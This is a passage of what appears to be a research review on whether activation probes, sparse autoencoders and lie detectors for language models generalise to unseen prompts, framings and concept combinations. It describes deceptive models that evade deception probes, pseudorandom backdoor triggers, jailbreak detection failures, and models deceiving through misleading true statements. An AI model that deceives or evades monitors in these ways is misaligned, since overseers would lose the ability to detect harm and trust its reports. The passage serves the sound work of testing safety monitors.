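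All these models were small, and the study did not test any safety methods. But Smith and colleagues found a similar weakness in SAE reconstructions, which reduced the performance of harmful-intent probes much more on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones. A developer who checks an SAE only on familiar prompts could easily overlook the information it loses.

### Predicting which rule a model learned

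In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on the other side. They trained 270 small models to judge whether strings of round brackets were valid. The training data fitted two rules, so a model could check either that a string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or that the brackets were properly nested. The data contained no strings like `)(`, which pass the first check but fail the second.

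All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On strings where the two rules gave different answers, some models followed the counting rule, others mostly followed the nesting rule, and a small group relied mainly on the first bracket. The researchers wanted to predict which rule a model would follow from its activity on familiar strings alone.

They looked for attention heads that tracked nesting errors. At position j, let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far. The nesting has gone wrong wherever

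o(j) < c(j)

This happens, for example, at a third bracket where o = 1 and c = 2. A head counted as hierarchical if its attention separated such positions from the others in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule on most of the new strings. Of all the models that did so, 32% had no hierarchical head, so the method missed them.

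The researchers then tested the predictors on models they had not used for fitting. The table gives the AUROC for identifying models that followed the nesting rule. In the last column, the test models also had a combination of depth and weight decay (a training setting that keeps weights small) that none of the models used for fitting had.

| Information used | New models, familiar settings | New models, unseen settings |
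|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A model's training settings predicted its rule better than its attention patterns did when those settings were familiar, so there was no need to look inside the model. On new settings, the training settings predicted the rule little better than chance, while the attention patterns remained moderately useful, scoring 0.73. This is encouraging for interpretability, but that score is far below the reliability a safety monitor needs.

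A second experiment used 79 larger models trained to turn English statements into questions. They could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front, and the training data again fitted both rules. A corresponding attention pattern predicted which rule a model had learned with an AUROC of 0.76. The models had the same training settings and differed essentially in their random starting weights and the order of their data, so differences in settings could not explain the result.

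Attention heads could predict a behaviour without causing it. The researchers disabled the heads' patterns by making each head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Disabling one type of hierarchical head made the bracket models worse at applying the nesting rule, but disabling another type, which was just as strongly associated with the rule, made them better at it. In the English models, disabling the relevant heads changed almost nothing. A developer may therefore be able to use an internal pattern as a warning sign without knowing what it does, but steering the model with that pattern could have the opposite of the intended effect.

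Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, reached a different conclusion about causes. They predicted whether language models would answer correctly in tasks such as recalling facts and following instructions. Out of distribution, features with a causal role in the model's answers predicted correctness better than features chosen without regard to cause. The two findings are compatible. Li and colleagues compared many models to learn which rule each followed, while Huang and colleagues predicted whether individual answers were correct, where it may matter more whether the computation behind the answer worked.

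Li and colleagues' success is also consistent with Friedman and colleagues' findings. A simplified model has to reproduce the original's predictions string by string, whereas Li and colleagues only had to sort models by rules they had described beforehand. They could also check how hundreds of models behaved on new strings. A company usually has a few large models and does not know which rules a future attack will separate. Li and colleagues expect individual attention heads to be less informative in larger models, but suggest that the geometry of a model's representations may give clues about its failures.

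*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that an interpretation should predict what a model will do under new conditions, and that researchers could use these predictions to design tests for failures that current evaluations miss. For example, a developer might predict that a misuse probe relies on requests being phrased as commands, then test it on harmful requests phrased as questions. Even a correct explanation of the probe would cover only the changes the developer thought to examine.

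### Triggers that look random

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that some failures cannot be predicted from any practical number of examples. The argument relies on pseudorandom functions, a standard tool in cryptography.

A pseudorandom function Fₖ turns an input x into a string of bits, using a secret key k. Anyone with the key can compute it quickly. Without the key, its outputs look random, even to someone who can choose inputs and see the results. Formally, let D be any efficient algorithm that tries to tell Fₖ from a truly random function R, and outputs 1 when it guesses "pseudorandom". Then

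| P(D outputs 1 when given Fₖ) − P(D outputs 1 when given R) | ≤ negl(λ)

Here λ is the key length, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1/λ, 1/λ² or one over any other power of λ. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some power of λ.

A model that misbehaves whenever the first bit of Fₖ(x) is 1 would misbehave on half of all inputs, and without the key these would look like a random selection. Haralambiev's definition also allows other ways of turning Fₖ(x) into a yes-or-no trigger, as long as a random string would give each answer half the time. Theorem 4.3 states that if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, then no efficient algorithm can predict which new inputs will set off such a trigger with an accuracy meaningfully above 50%. Most of modern cryptography depends on the assumption that one-way functions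 exist, which also implies that pseudorandom functions exist.

The proof shows that a successful predictor could break the pseudorandom function. Suppose a predictor is right 60% of the time, and a codebreaker has a function G that is either pseudorandom or truly random. The codebreaker simulates a model that misbehaves when the first bit of G(x) is 1, lets the predictor analyse it, and then tests the predictor on 1,000 new inputs. The predictor should get about 600 right if G is pseudorandom, but only about 500 if G is truly random, because each new bit is then an independent coin toss. A score above 550 almost certainly means that G is pseudorandom. But no efficient algorithm can make this distinction, so the predictor cannot exist.

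Haralambiev extends the theorem to probes, arguing that a probe is also an efficient algorithm and that the activations it reads can be computed efficiently from the input. This step needs a further assumption. A model that uses the trigger has to compute Fₖ(x), so its weights must contain the key in some form. If the model stores the trigger bit as one number in its activations, a linear probe could learn to read that number and would be right every time, even though the trigger would still look random to anyone who saw only the prompts.

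The paper acknowledges in an appendix that its proof treats the model's internal computation as a black box and assumes that the weights hide how it works. Closing this gap formally would require indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs was the original. Haralambiev leaves this step as a conjecture. Even if the weights are well hidden, a monitor that runs while the model answers might still catch the failure, because the model must eventually produce a harmful answer, and the text or the late activations may reveal it. The theorem is strongest against attempts to predict in advance which inputs will cause misbehaviour.

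### The Liar and the Fanatic

The paper's experiments test a different idea, that deception probes detect a conflict between what a model represents as helpful and what it does. Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to give hostile answers to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" gives the hostile answer directly, while the "Fanatic" first writes a justification that presents hostility as protecting the user. Both were hostile in about 95% or more of their answers to weight questions and rarely elsewhere.

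The probes used difference-in-means directions computed from short questions and answers about honesty and danger. One probe read the last token of the prompt. In the middle layers, where Haralambiev expects intent to form, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time, the Fanatic 21% and the unmodified model 33%. A second probe read the activations just before the final answer, after the Fanatic had written its justification. It flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic. Haralambiev reports similar results on Gemma 3 4B.

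This is good evidence that a probe for one sign of misbehaviour can miss the same behaviour when that sign is absent, but weaker evidence that the activations contain nothing to detect. On the second probe's scale, 0 is the average for dishonest calibration answers and 1 the average for honest ones. The Fanatic scored about 10 and the unmodified model around 0.55, so a detector that also flagged unusually high scores would have separated them easily. The first probe also gave different results in later layers. At the last layer reported, the Fanatic scored −1.23, further towards the dishonest end than the Liar at −0.86, while the unmodified model scored 0.42. Detection rates for single layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests that each is based on very few prompts.

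The Fanatic's success against the probe also depended on its exact words. When Haralambiev replaced its justification with a handwritten one that made the same point, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. If the Fanatic had evaded the probe because it had no internal conflict, the handwritten justification should have worked too, unless the model processes its own wording differently in some way that the paper does not identify.

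Both models reacted to an ordinary topic, which a simple text classifier could learn from a few examples. This is nothing like a pseudorandom trigger, so the experiments do not test the theorem. Haralambiev suggests that training models to justify their behaviour could push them towards triggers complex enough for the theorem to apply, but lists the actual complexity of such triggers as an open question.

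### Whether jailbreaks resemble the worst case

Ordinary jailbreaks look very different from a pseudorandom trigger, where knowing a million harmful inputs would not help anyone find the next one. Jailbreak tactics often work on many requests, which is why people collect and reuse them. Automated attacks such as GCG improve a prompt in small steps, and this works only if similar prompts tend to have similar effects.

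Detectors have also found patterns that carry over between jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues' probe ranked harmful prompts almost perfectly under two withheld jailbreaks, which would be impossible if harmful intent were pseudorandom in the activations. The less successful tests do not suggest randomness either. Kirch and colleagues' probes sometimes did worse than guessing on withheld attack methods, whereas a pseudorandom trigger would leave them at 50%. If that shortfall is more than noise, the probes had learned a real pattern that was reversed under the new method.

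People can also judge most harmful requests without a secret key. Someone who understands a disguised request for help with a cyberattack can usually tell that it is harmful. The labels are not arbitrary, although people may dispute them in borderline cases.

The worst case matters more when an adversary controls the model's training and can plant a trigger, which is the setting of earlier cryptographic results. An adversary with that much control also has simpler options, such as training the model to evade activation monitors.

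## Do models represent a combination as the sum of its parts?

Many new jailbreaks reuse familiar material, such as a known kind of harmful request in an unusual framing. Whether a probe recognises the combination depends partly on what happens to the model's activation when harmful content and unusual framing occur together. Let a be 1 for harmful content and 0 for harmless content, let b be 1 for an unusual framing and 0 for an ordinary one, and suppose that the activation is

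h = a·u + b·v + ab·w

The directions u and v have length 1 and are orthogonal (at right angles). The last term, w, is an interaction that appears only when harmful content comes in an unusual framing. If w is zero, the representation is additive.

Suppose a developer has no examples of harmful content in an unusual framing and trains a probe on the other three kinds of prompt. If training leaves the widest possible margin between harmful and harmless prompts, the probe reads the direction u with a threshold of 0.5. The unseen combination then scores

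u·(u + v + w) = 1 + u·w

If w = 0, the score is 1 and the probe detects the attack, but if w = −0.8u, the score is 0.2 and the probe misses it. The developer can't foresee this miss from the training prompts, because w is absent from all of them.

A probe can also fail when the representation is additive, as in the earlier example where all the harmful training prompts were commands. If w is zero and the developer trains the probe only on harmful prompts in unusual framings and harmless prompts in ordinary ones, the difference-in-means direction is u + v and the threshold halfway between the two groups is 1. Harmful prompts in ordinary framings and harmless prompts in unusual framings both score exactly 1, so the probe can't tell them apart.

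| Prompt | Score along u, if w = 0 | Score along u, if w = −0.8u | Score along u + v, if w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, ordinary framing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, ordinary framing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless, unusual framing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful, unusual framing | 1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The probe along u fails because of the representation, whereas better data would completely fix the probe along u + v.

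More data can sometimes compensate for an interaction too. With w = −0.8u, a developer with examples of the missing combination could lower the threshold to 0.1 and classify all four kinds of prompt correctly. But if w = −u, a harmful prompt in an unusual framing has activation v, the same as a harmless prompt in that framing, and no probe on that layer can separate them.

### From systematicity to SCAN

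In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that intelligence depends on systematicity, the ability to recombine known parts, and that the neural networks of the time did not explain it. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) credits Paul Smolensky with first proposing, in 1990, that a network could recombine parts by representing them with orthogonal vectors. A dot product with one of these vectors measures only the part it represents, just as the probe along u is unaffected by v.

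Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a test of systematicity, in 2018. Its commands combine a small set of actions and modifiers, such as "jump", "left" and "twice", and a network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. In a compositional split, researchers withhold some commands from training and test the network on them.

### What unseen combinations require

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ask what a representation must look like if simple classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts work on all the others. They set out three requirements for the classifiers, each of which identifies one concept.

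Divisibility means that for every combination of labels, there is some activation that the classifiers would label that way. Transferability means that classifiers trained on any permitted set of combinations are correct on all combinations. Stability means that training on a different permitted set would not change the probability that the classifiers assign to any concept in any input.

The main theorem covers concepts with two values each and linear classifiers trained in a standard way. It applies to two types of training set. The first contains just over half of all combinations. The second contains a starting combination and, for each concept, one combination that differs from it only in that concept. With ten concepts, the first type contains 513 of the 1,024 combinations and the second contains 11. With two concepts, both types contain three of the four combinations.

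Under these conditions, the three requirements hold only if the representation is additive and the shifts for different concepts are orthogonal. The proof relies on a known result that this kind of training converges on the boundary with the widest margin, which depends only on the training examples closest to it. For the choice of training set to make no difference, every example must lie equally close to the boundary, so changing the framing can't change the score for harm. Switching one concept therefore always shifts the activation by the same vector, which is additivity. The classifier for that concept points along this shift, and shifts in other concepts don't change its score, so they must be orthogonal to it.

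The opening example shows why additivity alone is not enough. If w stays at zero but u and v point partly in opposite directions, with u·v = −0.8, a widest-margin probe trained without harmful prompts in unusual framings still uses the direction u and a threshold of 0.5. Those prompts score u·(u + v) = 0.2, so the probe misses them, as before. If u and v point partly in the same direction, the probe can raise false alarms instead. When u·v = 0.6 and the training data lack harmless prompts in unusual framings, the probe again uses u and a threshold of 0.5, and it flags those harmless prompts because they score 0.6.

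Stability is the most demanding of the three requirements. A developer needs only one working probe and can tolerate some change in its probabilities after retraining. If w = −0.3u, for example, the representation is not additive, but the unseen combination scores 0.7 and the probe detects it. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation that may hold only approximately. Their theorem therefore describes the representation that perfect generalisation requires, but a model without that representation can still support a useful probe.

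They also prove a minimum size. To classify every combination of k concepts, linear classifiers need activations with at least k dimensions,

d ≥ k

however many values each concept has. Three concepts with 12 values each, for example, have 1,728 combinations, and three dimensions are enough to give each combination its own region.

### How additive image models are

Uselis and colleagues measured additivity in three families of image models. CLIP and SigLIP learn by matching images with captions, and DINO learns from images alone. The test images varied in labelled properties such as shape, colour and position. To estimate the component for a property, the team averaged the activations of all images that shared it. They then calculated

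R² = 1 − (squared error of the sum of components) / (total variation of the activations)

A perfectly additive representation scores 1. The team counted only the directions that classifiers for these properties use, and rescaled them so that a few strong directions could not dominate. The models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Their representations were therefore partly additive, but the sum of the parts left much of them unexplained.

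The components for different concepts were close to orthogonal, with average cosine similarities of 0.09 to 0.12. The average was 0.32 in an untrained network, so training seems to make the components more orthogonal.

The team also trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on held-out combinations. Models with a higher R² had more accurate probes, and this correlation held for much smaller and much larger training shares. It fits the theory, but better models may score higher on both measures for other reasons. The comparison with an untrained network can't rule this out, because an untrained network is worse at almost everything.

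A probe can also fail on an unseen combination even when R² is high. In the opening example with w = −0.8u, the best additive fit has a squared error of 0.16 across the four cells, out of a total variation of 1.68. R² without rescaling is about 0.90, yet the probe misses every attack in the unseen combination. An interaction orthogonal to u would lower R² without affecting this probe. Developers should therefore measure the interaction along the probe's direction.

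### More examples or more combinations

An earlier study by the same three researchers, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, examined what kind of training data produces additive representations. They trained image networks on two concepts with three values each and withheld three of the nine combinations. The networks were nearly perfect on familiar combinations. On unseen ones, accuracy fell by about 78% for recognising a handwritten digit but by only 3% for recognising a shape's orientation.

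Quadrupling the number of images of the same combinations hardly helped, and accuracy on unseen combinations still fell by 60% to 80%. That experiment was especially hard because each value appeared in only one combination. The same confounding makes the probe along u + v fail.

Adding combinations to the training data helped much more. With fewer than about 10% of the possible combinations, networks learned features that barely distinguished the concepts, and they performed at chance on unseen combinations. Between 25% and 75%, a probe trained on balanced data could recover each concept perfectly, but the networks' own classifiers were only 60% to 80% accurate on unseen combinations. The networks therefore represented the concepts, but not in a way that let a classifier generalise reliably to new combinations. Above 75%, R² exceeded 0.8 and accuracy on unseen combinations was over 90% on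 most datasets.

An additive representation needs far fewer examples. The researchers prove that two combinations per value are enough for a linear classifier to handle all the rest, provided that the component vectors are otherwise independent. With ten values of each concept, that means 20 combinations out of 100. In the opening example, the activation for the missing cell follows from the other three:

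h(1,1) = h(1,0) + h(0,1) − h(0,0)

This equation holds only if w is zero.

The team then trained probes on pretrained image models, including CLIP and DINO, using some combinations of concepts and testing on unseen ones. Some of the probes were small nonlinear networks with up to two hidden layers. The probes did better than a network trained from scratch, but all of them improved with more training combinations. When the team instead estimated additive components from two combinations per value, the best model was more than 90% accurate on at least one concept in every dataset but much less accurate on some others. CLIP did best on colours and DINOv2 on shapes. If harm concepts vary as much in a language model, a probe for one kind of misuse might work on new framings while a probe trained the same way for another kind does not.

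### Interactions in language models

Image datasets have a few distinct properties that can combine freely, but in language the meaning of a part often depends on the rest of the sentence. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits the activation for a word in a grammatical role into the same kinds of term as the opening example. For "walk" used as a verb, one component represents "walk" in any role, another represents verbs in general, and an interaction term represents whatever is specific to "walk" as a verb.

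They found an interaction in all six pretrained language models, and it grew from layer to layer. The components for words and roles were nearly orthogonal, as Uselis and colleagues' theorem requires, but the interaction overlapped with both. This kind of interaction matters to a probe because w affects the score only if it lies partly along the direction that the probe reads. The overlap alone does not determine whether an interaction raises or lowers the score.

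The researchers also trained small networks on artificial languages in which they controlled every component. Even when the language was purely additive, networks with a standard non-linear activation function had a detectable interaction in 45% of runs, compared with about 5% expected by chance. In the widest networks, the median interaction was only about 0.6% of the representation. Some departure from additivity therefore seems to be a normal by-product of non-linear networks, and its size and direction matter more than its presence.

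Some interactions are essential to the task. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the start and end of one period, such as January to March, and the start of another period of the same length, such as May. The model had to supply the end of the second period, July. A sum of separate components for January and March contains both months but not the gap between them, so any part of the activation organised by the gap must be an interaction.

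The team averaged activations over all combinations of months to isolate each term, then removed terms one at a time from the last token as Llama 3.1 8B ran. Removing the interaction between the first two months sharply reduced accuracy around layers 15 to 17. From layer 18, removing the interaction among all three months had the same effect. Two other interactions were just as neatly organised in the activations, but removing them made almost no difference. In the later layers, keeping only the three-way interaction and the overall average even made the model more accurate.

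Some safety rules have the same structure as the month task. Suppose a request for access to an account is harmful unless the requester owns the account. If the owner and the requester can each be Alice or Bob, the request is harmful when the names differ. No linear probe can apply this rule to an additive representation of the names, because neither name makes a request more harmful by itself. The model has to compute whether the names match, and the detector has to read that interaction. A rule that forbids two concepts from appearing together is easier to apply. With an additive, orthogonal representation, a probe along u + v with a threshold of 1.5 flags prompts only when both concepts are present.

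Additivity therefore helps when a concept should mean the same thing in every context, as GAVEL's elements should, but it is a drawback when the harm lies in how the parts relate. Negation also changes what the rest of a sentence implies, so researchers have tested probes on negated statements.

### Superposition

An activation typically has a few thousand dimensions, but a language model probably needs to represent far more concepts than that. Superposition means storing more concepts than dimensions by giving them directions that are not all orthogonal. Uselis and colleagues' bound does not rule this out, because it applies to concepts that can occur in every possible combination, whereas superposition relies on only a few concepts being active at once.

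Packing many concepts into few dimensions makes them harder for a linear probe to read, even if the representation is exactly additive. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million concepts, of which 100 are active at a time. In theory, a non-linear method can recover the active concepts from about 920 dimensions, but a linear one needs about 20,000. A common activation size is 4,096 dimensions, which in this example would be enough for the non-linear method but not the linear one.

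They demonstrated the problem on synthetic activations made by adding concept vectors. In the simplest case, three concepts share two dimensions, and at most two are active at once. The training data include the first concept with the second, and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. A linear probe for the first concept can fit the training data well but fail on the withheld pair. In larger tests, a non-linear decoder that knew the true concept vectors was about 97% accurate on withheld combinations. With up to 500 concepts, a linear probe was about 83% accurate. The activations therefore still contained most of the information that the linear probe missed.

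In real models, unlike in this synthetic setting, nobody knows the true concept vectors. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested two language models, but they didn't withhold any combinations, so the results don't show how often probes on real activations fail for this reason.

### Predicting which combinations will fail

Lu and colleagues' method, Adversarial Concept Search, uses superposition to predict which combinations a model will get wrong before anyone tests it on them. In theory, a model could decode overlapping directions without error. The researchers suppose that decoding is imperfect in practice, and that concepts with similar directions then disturb each other, which they call interference.

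Their measure, compositional interference (CI), is

CI(C) = max over i in S of (1/|S|) · Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

where the sum runs over every other direction j in S. Here C is a combination of concepts, S is the set of directions relevant to it, |S| is their number, and cos(aᵢ, aⱼ) is the cosine similarity of two directions. Suppose there are three directions, with similarities of 0.6 between the first and second, 0.1 between the first and third, and 0.2 between the second and third. The second direction has the largest total overlap, 0.8, so CI is 0.8/3, or about 0.27. If all the directions are orthogonal, CI is zero.

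The directions come from prompts that contain each concept separately. For a question about Spain's capital asked in Dutch, the team recorded the activation for the English question and a set of directions typical of Dutch text. They did not need the translated question to calculate CI, but they used 10% of the examples to choose which layer to read, so a developer would still have to test some combinations.

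To test the predictions, the researchers ranked combinations from highest to lowest CI and checked whether the model's errors were concentrated near the top. They measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). Precision is the share of selected combinations that are errors, and PR-AUC summarises it as the selection extends down the ranking to include more of the errors. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about the same as the model's overall error rate, so the baseline varies with that rate.

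On SCAN, the team trained small language models on different shares of the possible commands, always using 100,000 training examples. The smallest model was 17% accurate on new commands when its examples covered 4% of the distinct commands, and 95% accurate when they covered 32%. This agrees with the image study's finding that variety matters more than quantity. CI beat the baseline in all 11 settings where the models made neither too few nor too many errors for a reliable comparison.

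Lu and colleagues took their two-step questions from a dataset in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025). A typical question asks for the birth year of a book's author. The team kept only questions for which the model could answer both steps separately, so that the remaining errors came from combining the steps. The multilingual test covered facts in ten languages. The table shows selected results, including the weakest.

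| Task | Model | Random ranking | Ranking by CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 4% of commands in training | 12-dimensional model | 0.297 | 0.459 |
| SCAN, 8% of commands in training | 8-dimensional model | 0.532 | 0.572 |
| SCAN, 16% of commands in training | 64-dimensional model | 0.015 | 0.076 |
| Two-step questions | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| | OLMo 7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |
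| Facts in Dutch | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.219 | 0.419 |
| Facts in Korean | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.710 | 0.769 |
| Facts in Japanese | Llama 2 7B | 0.398 | 0.412 |
| Facts in Chinese | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.237 | 0.226 |

CI helped in nearly every case, but usually only modestly. Among the two-step questions for Llama 3.2, CI's correlation with a correct answer was only −0.21. The correlation with accuracy was far stronger when averaged over groups of questions with similar CI, so CI is better at finding difficult groups than at predicting single answers. Chinese was an exception. Qwen was trained on a lot of Chinese text, so it may recall some facts in Chinese without going through the representation it uses for English.

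The two-step result also depends on correcting for task and prompt format. Activations cluster by both, so the team subtracts each cluster's average before comparing directions. Without this correction, the score for Llama 3.2 fell from 0.873 to 0.778, slightly below the random baseline. Jailbreak templates differ greatly in format, so anyone who applied the method to jailbreaks would face the same problem.

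One of the team's own checks suggests that CI's predictive power comes mostly from what the models have in common, such as the training data and the task. They trained 75 SCAN models on identical data with different random starting points, then compared how well each model's own CI ranking and those of the other 74 predicted its errors. On average, a model's own ranking came 42nd out of 75, counting up from the worst predictor, where chance would put it 38th. The difference was statistically significant but small.

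These experiments predict wrong answers, which differ from safety failures. A successful jailbreak usually gets a competent answer to a harmful request. If the framing interferes with the request, the model may misunderstand what is being asked and give a useless answer, much as disguised prompts lowered Claude's scores on difficult science questions. An attack is most dangerous when the model combines content and framing correctly but the probe misses the harmful content. Calculating CI between the probe's direction and the framing might help find such attacks, but Lu and colleagues did not test detectors.

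Khandelwal and Pavlick's results raise another problem for detectors that look for separate parts. Depending on the task, a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model failed 20% to 100% of the questions whose steps it could answer separately. When it succeeded, its activations sometimes contained a clear trace of the intermediate answer and sometimes contained none. On questions about the birth year of a film's director, the researchers could not find the director in the activations, even when the model gave the right year. Their main method translates activations into words, so it could miss a trace in another form. But if models can also skip steps in harmful requests, a monitor that looks for one of those steps may never find it.

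### Measuring harm concepts

Researchers could settle much of this by making the same measurements on harm concepts in large language models. For one kind of harmful content and one framing, they would need prompts in all four cells of the opening example. The average activations in those cells give the interaction directly:

w = h(1,1) − h(1,0) − h(0,1) + h(0,0)

They would then train a probe with direction p on three of the cells and calculate p·w. If the withheld attacks score below the threshold but would score well above it without this term, the interaction explains the miss. If p·w is close to zero and the probe still misses them, the cause is more likely to be the training data or the threshold. Repeating this for many harms and framings would show whether large negative values of p·w are common, and whether CI can predict them from separate prompts.

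Existing jailbreak experiments often lack one of the cells needed to calculate w. Doda's, for example, had no harmless requests inside jailbreak templates. Barin-Pacela and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of natural-language concepts. The measurements would also have to cover many layers, since a probe might fail in a late layer, where Houghton and colleagues found the largest interactions, but work in an earlier one.

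## Do probes and sparse features keep their meaning in new combinations?

Researchers have already covered all four combinations for one concept, truth. A statement can be true or false, and it can be affirmative ("The earth orbits the sun") or negated ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"). A probe that detects truth should classify statements correctly in all four combinations, including any missing from its training data. Such a probe would also help with safety, because a developer could use it to notice when a model writes something that its own activations represent as false.

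### Truth and negation

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested a probe design by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell on LLaMA 30B, an outdated Meta model. The probes were small neural networks that read the activation at the last word of a statement. They were trained on affirmative statements about topics such as animals, cities and chemical elements, and did fairly well on topics left out of training. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the test statements. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

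| Test statements | Negated statements in training | Last layer | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science facts | None | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Science facts, negated | None | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Science facts, negated | About companies | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Companies | None | 72.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Companies, negated | None | 55.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
| Companies, negated | About science facts | 56.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

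The probes did worse than guessing in five of six tests when their training data contained no negations. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in other data.

Adding negated statements on another subject helped only a little. However, the added set about companies had 550 statements, compared with more than 16,000 affirmative ones, so a probe could ignore negation and still fit about 97% of its training data. The training data also included the affirmative versions of the test statements, which have the opposite labels. A probe that had partly memorised those facts would tend to get their negations wrong.

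Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements and found a simple explanation for the reversal. They approximate the activation for statement j in dataset i as

a_ij ≈ μᵢ + τ_ij·t_G + τ_ij·pᵢ·t_P

Here μᵢ is the average activation for the dataset, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does the same for affirmative statements, but with negated ones it points the opposite way, towards the false statements. The team finds both directions by minimising the squared difference between the activations this formula predicts and the real ones.

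Suppose t_G = (1, 0), t_P = (0, 2) and the dataset averages are zero. "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'one'" is true and affirmative, so its activation is (1, 2). "The Spanish word 'dos' does not mean 'enemy'" is true and negated, so its activation is (1, −2). A difference-in-means probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction (1, 2). It gives the first statement a score of 5 and the second −3, so with a threshold of zero it labels the second false. A probe trained on both forms learns the direction (1, 0) and gives both statements a score of 1.

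When t_G and t_P are orthogonal, the first probe gives a true negated statement the score |t_G|² − |t_P|². If t_P is longer than t_G, the probe classifies negated statements backwards, and if they have the same length, it can't tell true ones from false ones. The reversal fits the accuracies below 50% in the table, which would be surprising if the activations contained no information about the truth of negated statements.

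The last term of the formula depends on truth and polarity together, and this kind of interaction can make a probe fail on an unseen combination. Here the interaction is large but harmless to any probe that reads only t_G. But a developer who has only affirmative statements cannot tell t_G from t_P.

On Llama 3 8B, the truth direction t_G separated true from false statements almost perfectly on topics left out of training, for both affirmative and negated statements. It also worked on logical structures absent from training, including conjunctions of the form "It is the case both that … and that …". A direction learned only from affirmative statements about cities worked on affirmative science facts but not on negated statements. Adding negated statements about cities to the training data fixed this and also improved the separation of true and false conjunctions. Adding conjunctions as well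 helped only marginally.

However, the formula leaves out something specific to conjunctions, even if it matters little for accuracy. After the team removed both truth directions from the training activations, a direction learned from city statements no longer worked on other topics. But if the training data included conjunctions, the learned direction did work on conjunctions about other topics.

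Later work suggests that the result depends on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that not all language models have a consistent truth direction, and that more capable models have stronger ones, particularly for negation. Probes trained on simple statements again generalised to logical transformations of those statements.

### Unseen kinds of lie

Bürger and colleagues tested lie detection on lies told by the model itself, rather than false statements from a dataset, using 26 role-play scenarios, each with and without a reason to lie. In one, the model is an estate agent who needs to sell a house that has termites. Llama 3 8B gave 208 responses, of which the first author judged 49 to be clear lies and 55 to be clear truths. The table compares four detectors trained only on simple factual statements. TTPD, the team's own method, combines t_G with a direction for polarity.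 Contrast-consistent search finds a direction from pairs of opposite statements without using truth labels.

| Detector | Accuracy on unseen topics | Accuracy on role-play lies |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| Logistic regression | 94.6 | 79 |
| Difference in means | 92.2 | 90.5 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8 | 73 |

Logistic regression was the best method on unseen topics but lost about 16 points on lies, while the cruder difference in means lost less than two. A developer who chose a detector by testing it on new topics would therefore have picked the wrong one for catching lies. The lie test is small, and it left out the other 104 responses, many of them ambiguous, which probably made it easier than real monitoring.

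Later tests have been less encouraging. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that linear classifiers could separate the activations behind a model's correct answers from those behind its mistakes, but failed to transfer from one task to another. This doesn't directly contradict Bürger and colleagues' result, because a model that gets an answer wrong may still represent that answer as true. If so, a classifier that predicts mistakes has to rely on something else, such as signs that a question is difficult, and those signs could well differ between tasks.

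Anthropic's alignment science blog cites Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, as finding that lie detectors fail to generalise across types of lie. One possible reason is that developers often train detectors on off-policy lies, which are false statements that someone else wrote and attributed to the model. A detector trained on these may learn to recognise when the model is processing an unlikely sentence attributed to it. That signal may be absent when the model produces the lie itself, which is called an on-policy lie.

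Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open-weight models can reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false. Suppose the estate agent is asked about termites and truthfully says that the last inspection found none, but leaves out that it took place ten years ago. A truth probe should label this answer true, so a developer who wants to catch it needs a probe for a different concept.

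### SAE features across domains

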